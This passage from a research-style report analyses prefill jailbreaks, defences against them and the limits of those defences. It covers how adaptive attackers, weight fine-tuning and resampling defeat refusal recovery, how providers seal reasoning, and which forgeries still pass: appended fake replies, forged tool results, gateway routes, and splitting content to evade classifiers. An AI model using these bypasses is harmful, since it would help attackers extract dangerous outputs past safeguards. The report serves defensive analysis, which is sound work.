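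The average success rate of prefills of 5 to 25 tokens fell from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. Prefills succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B. But they still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 percentage points.

Llama 3 8B was also the model that this training protected best against attacks on the prompt, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average. So a model can have several refusal mechanisms that work at the start of a reply and still fail to refuse when the attacker writes that start. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need training on prefills.

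*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defends mainly against abliteration, an attack that removes the refusal direction from a model's weights. The attacker finds this direction by comparing the model's average internal numbers on harmful and harmless requests. INSEP trains the model so that the two averages nearly coincide along that direction, leaving little difference for the attacker to find. A separate part of the training teaches the model to recover from a tampered start by refusing after an affirmative opening. Each opening is drawn at random from a pool of 86 that includes plain agreement, headings and the first line of a numbered list.

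The researchers tested eight models with openings that were not in the pool. The average harm score, on a scale where 1 is the most harmful, was 0.339 without a defence and 0.036 with INSEP. Prefill training accounted for only part of this reduction. On Qwen2.5 7B, the score was 0.101 without a defence, 0.062 with INSEP but no prefill training, and 0.022 with the full version of INSEP. Adding the same prefill training to another defence, ReFAT, cut its score from 0.532 to 0.199.

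These openings were short, so the results do not show how INSEP would handle a 500-token prefill. They do show that a low harm score can come with excessive refusals. Latent adversarial training, a rival method, scored only 0.003 under prefills, but the version of Llama 3.2 1B trained with it refused about 87% of harmless requests.

### What if the attacker knows about the defence?

A defence can do well against existing attacks and fail against someone who designs an attack around it. It also has to survive on a machine that the attacker controls, if it is meant to protect an open model. The evidence on these two points is uneven:

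| Defence | Where it is stored | Attacks adapted to the defended model | What happens if the attacker runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Weights | Attacks on the prompt | 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut refusals from 90% to 10% |
| Fail-closed alignment | Weights | Attacks on the prompt | Blocking one refusal direction succeeds at most 17% of the time |
| INSEP | Weights | Edits to the weights | 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning remove nearly all the benefit |
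| Any-Depth Alignment | Serving software | None reported | The attacker leaves it out |
| J-Anchor | Serving software | None reported | The attacker leaves it out |

Coalson and Hong ran the most relevant tests of adapted attacks. They optimised three kinds of prompt attack separately against each defended model. None succeeded more than 4% of the time against fail-closed alignment on the five main models, but against recovery training, one succeeded 43% of the time on Qwen2.5 14B and another 64.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. These attackers could change only the request. In the prefill test, Coalson and Hong used one standard opening per request and did not look for openings that worked better on the defended models.

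Struppek and colleagues found that attack success varied widely across their 23 kinds of prefill, and that the best kind differed between models. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP with two forms of opening, and the main short-prefill test of J-Anchor used a single fixed one. An informed attacker could easily start by trying a few dozen more.

An attacker might also get past J-Anchor by rewording the request before adding the prefill. J-Anchor acts only if the model reacts to the request itself, and rewording could weaken that reaction. Coalson and Hong found that six existing prompt attacks reduced activity along the main refusal direction by up to 83%. The attacker would also have to weaken the harm signal, because either signal can trigger the defence.

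An attacker could similarly search for text that the probe in Any-Depth Alignment classifies as harmless but that still gets the model to continue. Brugere and colleagues cite a finding by Bailey and colleagues that attackers can change a model's internal activity enough to evade this kind of classifier without changing what the model does. Zhang and colleagues tested the probe against four well-known jailbreaks, none of which was designed to fool it.

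### What if the attacker runs the model?

Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor are extra steps in the software that generates text, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out, as with the sampler defences for diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for services where the operator controls the software.

Trained-in refusal is part of the weights, so it comes with every download. An attacker has to change the weights to remove it, but this can take very little training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The model's probabilities changed most for the first few tokens of a reply. It had given the tokens of a compliant opening the lowest probability, so they produced the largest corrections during fine-tuning.

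Their recovery-trained model lasted longer in several tests but remained vulnerable. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo recovery training. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions reduced Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%, probably because the new examples train the model only to continue helpfully and never to recover from a tampered start.

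INSEP resisted edits to the weights well. On Llama 3.2 1B, the strongest abliteration attack scored 0.146 for harm, compared with 0.832 on the undefended model. But after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the scores were 0.717 and 0.727. None of the six other defences did much better.

An attacker with a private copy may not need to fine-tune it. The invented model from earlier has a 20% chance of turning back at each sentence, but the attacker can delete any sentence in which it refuses and have it try again from the same place. If the chance stays at 20%, each usable sentence takes 1.25 attempts on average, so a 20-sentence harmful answer takes about 25 attempts. At a 99% chance of refusal per sentence, it would take about 2,000, which is slower but still practical on a machine the attacker controls.

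Recovery is more useful when a company runs the model and a customer can write only the opening of the reply, because the customer can't turn off the company's checks and the company can limit repeated attempts. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models hosted on the company's servers. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' probe still stopped more than 99% of replies with a 100-token prefill. After harmful fine-tuning, it stopped about 90% on Gemma 2 and nearly all on Llama-2.

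The company can also restrict what fine-tuning changes. Qi and colleagues tried a training rule that penalises large changes to the first five tokens of a reply. Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies to 88.9% with the usual rule, but to 4.6% with the penalty. On three legitimate tasks, fine-tuning with the penalty worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. This protection works only while the company controls the training, because someone with a private copy of the weights would use the usual rule.

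## Can providers keep users from altering the state?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop accepting prefills, seal the model's reasoning so that users can't edit it unnoticed, and check what the model writes regardless of what came before. It then doesn't have to depend on the model recovering from a tampered start. Anthropic does all three on its newest models.

### Why did Anthropic stop accepting prefills?

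Anthropic once promoted prefilling as a feature. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, it recommended prefills for formatting and for keeping Claude in character during role play. In the guide's code example, a user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer writes an opening that picks green and stops at "because", so Claude only has to supply a reason for the developer's choice.

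Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without support for prefills, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. It explains in *Prompting best practices* that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of a prefill unnecessary. That explains why developers can manage without prefills, but not why Anthropic removed the option. Jailbreaks may have been part of the reason, though the explanation doesn't mention them.

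The guide lists five common uses and suggests replacements:

| Former use of a prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, which make the reply follow a given schema |
| Skipping the introduction | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks for the rest |
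| Reminding the model of its role or context | Reminders in user messages, tools or summaries |

Most of these replacements let a developer ask for a particular opening, but Claude still generates every token and can refuse. Structured outputs come closest to a prefill because the schema fixes a few words of the reply, the field names.

The change broke existing software. The developer ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had allowed no deprecation period, and wrote a tool that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the reply with that text. In a forum post titled *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that sessions ran normally at first and then failed with the new error. The user suspected that the tool sometimes sent a history ending in an assistant message, which the API treats as a prefill.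 Agno, which makes software for building agents, announced in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that it had fixed a similar problem by adding a user message to the end of such histories.

Developers can still write assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so a user could invent a reply in which Claude agreed to help, then ask it to continue. This attack is probably weaker than a prefill, because Claude still writes the opening of its new reply, where refusal training has the most effect.

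Anthropic has removed some other ways to control how a reply begins. If a Claude model lets developers force a tool call, the forced reply starts with that call and contains no reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, requests that force a tool call are rejected by Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards. Fable is Anthropic's line of models for long coding and research tasks, and Mythos is a version for approved customers.

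Opus 5.5, Fable and Mythos also don't let users turn reasoning off. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 still let them skip the reasoning before a reply, except at the two highest effort settings. These restrictions could help with safety, since emptying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made it answer many more harmful requests. That result may not carry over to Claude.

### How can a server tell that someone edited the conversation?

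If the user's software resends the conversation with every request, the server needs a way to recognise its own earlier work. It can keep a secret key $K$ and use it to compute a short code, called a message authentication code, from each block of reasoning $r_t$ and everything before it, $c_t$:

$$\tau_t = \text{MAC}_K(c_t, r_t).$$

The user's software stores the code and returns it with the next request. The server recomputes the code from the context $c'$ and reasoning $r'$ that it receives, and accepts the block only if

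$$\text{MAC}_K(c', r') = \tau_t.$$

Suppose a user asks about a flat that rents for £900 a month, and the model reasons about whether the user can afford it. If the user later changes 900 to 1,900 in the original message, the codes no longer match, even though the reasoning is unchanged. The user can't compute a new code without the key, and a random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in $3 \times 10^{38}$ tries. An ordinary checksum would not be enough, because anyone who edits the text can recompute it.

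This formula is only an illustration. Anthropic tells developers to treat its own code as opaque, and its actual construction may be different.

A code protects only the text it covers:

| What the user does | Code covers the block alone | Code covers the block and everything before it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the reasoning | Detected | Detected |
| Changes an earlier message | Missed | Detected |
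| Moves the block to another conversation | Missed | Detected |
| Deletes this block and all later ones | Missed | Missed |
| Adds a forged reply after the block | Missed | Missed |

### Which parts of a conversation does Anthropic seal?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning as readable text, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the original, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic made this change in May 2025. Many newer models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it.

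When the user's software sends a block back, the server decrypts the copy and gives Claude the original reasoning. If the block came without a summary, the server ignores anything the user writes in the empty space. It also uses the encrypted field to verify that Claude produced the block, so a user can't submit invented reasoning as genuine.

At first, users could still keep a genuine block and change the messages before it. Anthropic began checking for this on 1 September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1. The server now returns an error if the system prompt, the tool descriptions or any earlier message has changed since the model generated the block.

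The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse from them. Its documentation is inconsistent about Mythos 5.1, which *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* exempts and *Thinking* includes.

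Developers can choose to have the server drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error. Claude then answers the edited conversation without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure, because Claude may have to write much more to make up for the missing reasoning.

This option also makes the check less likely to alert users to tampering. If a thief changed an early message in a user's saved history and left the later reasoning in place, the default setting would produce an error that the user might investigate. With this option, the altered message would reach Claude, and the only sign would be a note that the user's software might not display.

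On the 5.2 models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked account. In any other account, the server drops the block without returning an error. One purpose of this restriction is to keep private information in the reasoning from leaking when someone shares a transcript.

### What is the seal for?

Anthropic introduced the conversation check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could edit the messages before a block to make Claude decrypt its hidden reasoning and print it. Anthropic says organised campaigns do this on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. Tying blocks to accounts also makes it harder for these campaigns to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

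The company's safety reason for the check is that a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. But it does not present the check as a defence against jailbreaks, and a user who wants a harmful answer doesn't particularly need to keep Claude's earlier reasoning.

The check might still make one jailbreak harder. Ye and colleagues' forgeries relied on samples of the target model's reasoning. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and has a different model write the summaries, so a summary may be a poor guide to Claude's style. Several Anthropic models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning. An attacker would have to get around these obstacles to imitate Claude, or try a style copied from another model.

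### What do OpenAI and Google do?

OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers or leave the customer to store it. If the customer stores it, OpenAI can return an encrypted copy of the reasoning for the customer's software to send back later. OpenAI does not provide this copy for conversations it stores. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complained that this prevented them from moving a conversation to another project or resuming it after 30 days.

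The encrypted reasoning appears to work only within one organisation. Poixe, a gateway that spreads its customers' requests over many OpenAI accounts, warns of errors when a request reaches a different organisation from the one that produced the reasoning. Its solution is to remove the encrypted reasoning from requests, so the model continues without it. The errors show that OpenAI checks which organisation the reasoning came from, but not whether it also checks the surrounding messages.

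OpenAI encrypts the summaries that replace long histories, though early versions of Codex left them as plain text. Anthropic signs its summaries, as it describes in *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

Google's Gemini API has a counterpart called thought signatures, which the customer's software also returns with later requests.

### What can users still forge?

Even when a provider seals Claude's reasoning, a user can delete the earlier reasoning and rewrite the visible messages. No sealed block then remains to reveal the change. The missing reasoning isn't suspicious either, because Claude often answers easy questions without any.

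Users don't have to delete anything if they add the forgery at the end. Suppose a conversation contains one genuine exchange. The user adds a question, a made-up reply in which Claude agrees to something, and a new request. Everything before the genuine block of reasoning is unchanged, so that block passes the check. Claude's next block of reasoning will depend on the made-up reply, and the check will then protect the forgery against further edits.

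Banning such additions would also block legitimate uses. According to Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, a developer can have another company's model take a turn and add its answer to the history as ordinary text. To reject made-up replies, the server would also have to sign every visible reply, which would break these mixed conversations.

Storing the conversation on the server would prevent users from rewriting old messages. But if the service also lets users start a conversation with a history they supply, they can put forged messages in that history.

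Tool results are even harder to authenticate. When an agent runs a tool on the user's computer, the provider never sees the original result, so it has nothing to compare with the text it receives. A signature from the tool could reveal changes made in transit, but not a forgery by a user who controls the tool.

Forged reasoning in a chat message or web page also avoids the check because it isn't presented as a sealed block. None of these measures can stop people who run open-weight models themselves from altering the state.

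Even on a closed model, protection may depend on how the customer reaches it. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, says in one guide that on Fable 5.1, edits that would cause an error if sent directly to Anthropic succeed through its service. If so, someone with a new account could avoid the check by using the gateway. Anthropic's decision to cover all accounts on Fable 5.2 should make this harder.

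### What do legitimate users lose?

Many honest developers edit old messages, for example to shorten a long history, insert reminders or change the available tools during a task. Anthropic thinks shortening histories is probably the most common reason developers will need to change their code. It now offers to summarize long histories itself, and lets developers add instructions and tools later in the conversation without editing the beginning. Leaving the beginning unchanged also lowers the cost, because the server can reuse its cache more often.

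When developers remove a secret or a malicious instruction, Anthropic tells them to also remove all the reasoning that came after it. This is a sensible precaution, since that reasoning may repeat the secret or follow the instruction, and developers can't read it to check. In work on caches, Zhu and colleagues similarly found that deleted reasoning continued to influence later answers.

Developers can still test how an agent would have responded to a different tool result. They can cut the conversation after that result, change the result and run the agent again from there. All the earlier reasoning stays valid, and they lose reasoning only if they also keep the later turns. OpenRouter suggests that developers check whether their own software makes such edits by turning on the option to drop blocks and logging which blocks the server reports dropping.

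The loss is greater for outside researchers. Zhang and colleagues could measure how prefills weakened Claude Sonnet 4's refusals because that model accepted prefills. Nobody can run the same test through the public API on Claude 4.6 or later. Researchers can ask Anthropic for access to some retired models, such as Opus 4.1, but testing those won't show how current models behave.

Removing the prefill may therefore hide a weakness without fixing it. That is a reasonable trade-off while the company controls every copy of the model, but the weakness would matter again if someone stole the weights. Anthropic can still run prefill tests internally or give selected researchers special access, and publishing the results could show outsiders whether its newer models have learned to recover.

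### Can a classifier catch the harmful answer instead?

An output classifier is a separate model that reads a reply and blocks harmful text, whether the user or the model wrote the beginning. A company that hosts an open model can therefore use one and still allow prefills.

But tampering makes the classifier's job harder by removing the first line of defence. Take the invented model from earlier, which gives a harmful answer to 0.09% of plain requests and 90% of prefilled ones. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, independently each time:

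| | Plain request | Prefilled request |
|---|---|---|
| One try, no classifier | 0.09% | 90% |
| One try, with classifier | 0.0045% | 4.5% |
| 115 tries, with classifier | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The classifier cuts the success rate of a single try by the same factor in both columns, but an attacker who uses a prefill and keeps trying almost always succeeds. Real tries are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one answer will probably block similar ones. Anthropic also counts declined requests towards a customer's usage limits, which slows repeated attempts.

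The probe in Any-Depth Alignment does a similar job using the model's activations. It stopped most attacks that used long prefills, but the attackers did not try to fool it.

Claude Opus 5.5 has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When one declines a request, the response includes the policy area, and the developer's software can send the conversation to another model. The permitted replacement models can't read the first model's reasoning, but they would still receive any forged visible messages, so they need their own safeguards. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives no figures for how often the classifiers catch harmful answers in tampered conversations.

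The provider also has to decide how much of the conversation a classifier should read. If it reads only the new text, it may miss an answer that depends on the prefill. For example, an attacker could name the ingredients in the prefill and leave the model to supply only the quantities, which might look like any other list of numbers. If the classifier reads everything, it can match the quantities to the ingredients, but a forged history might mislead it too. An attacker could insert a fake tool result confirming that the user works in a licensed laboratory, and the classifier might have no way to check.
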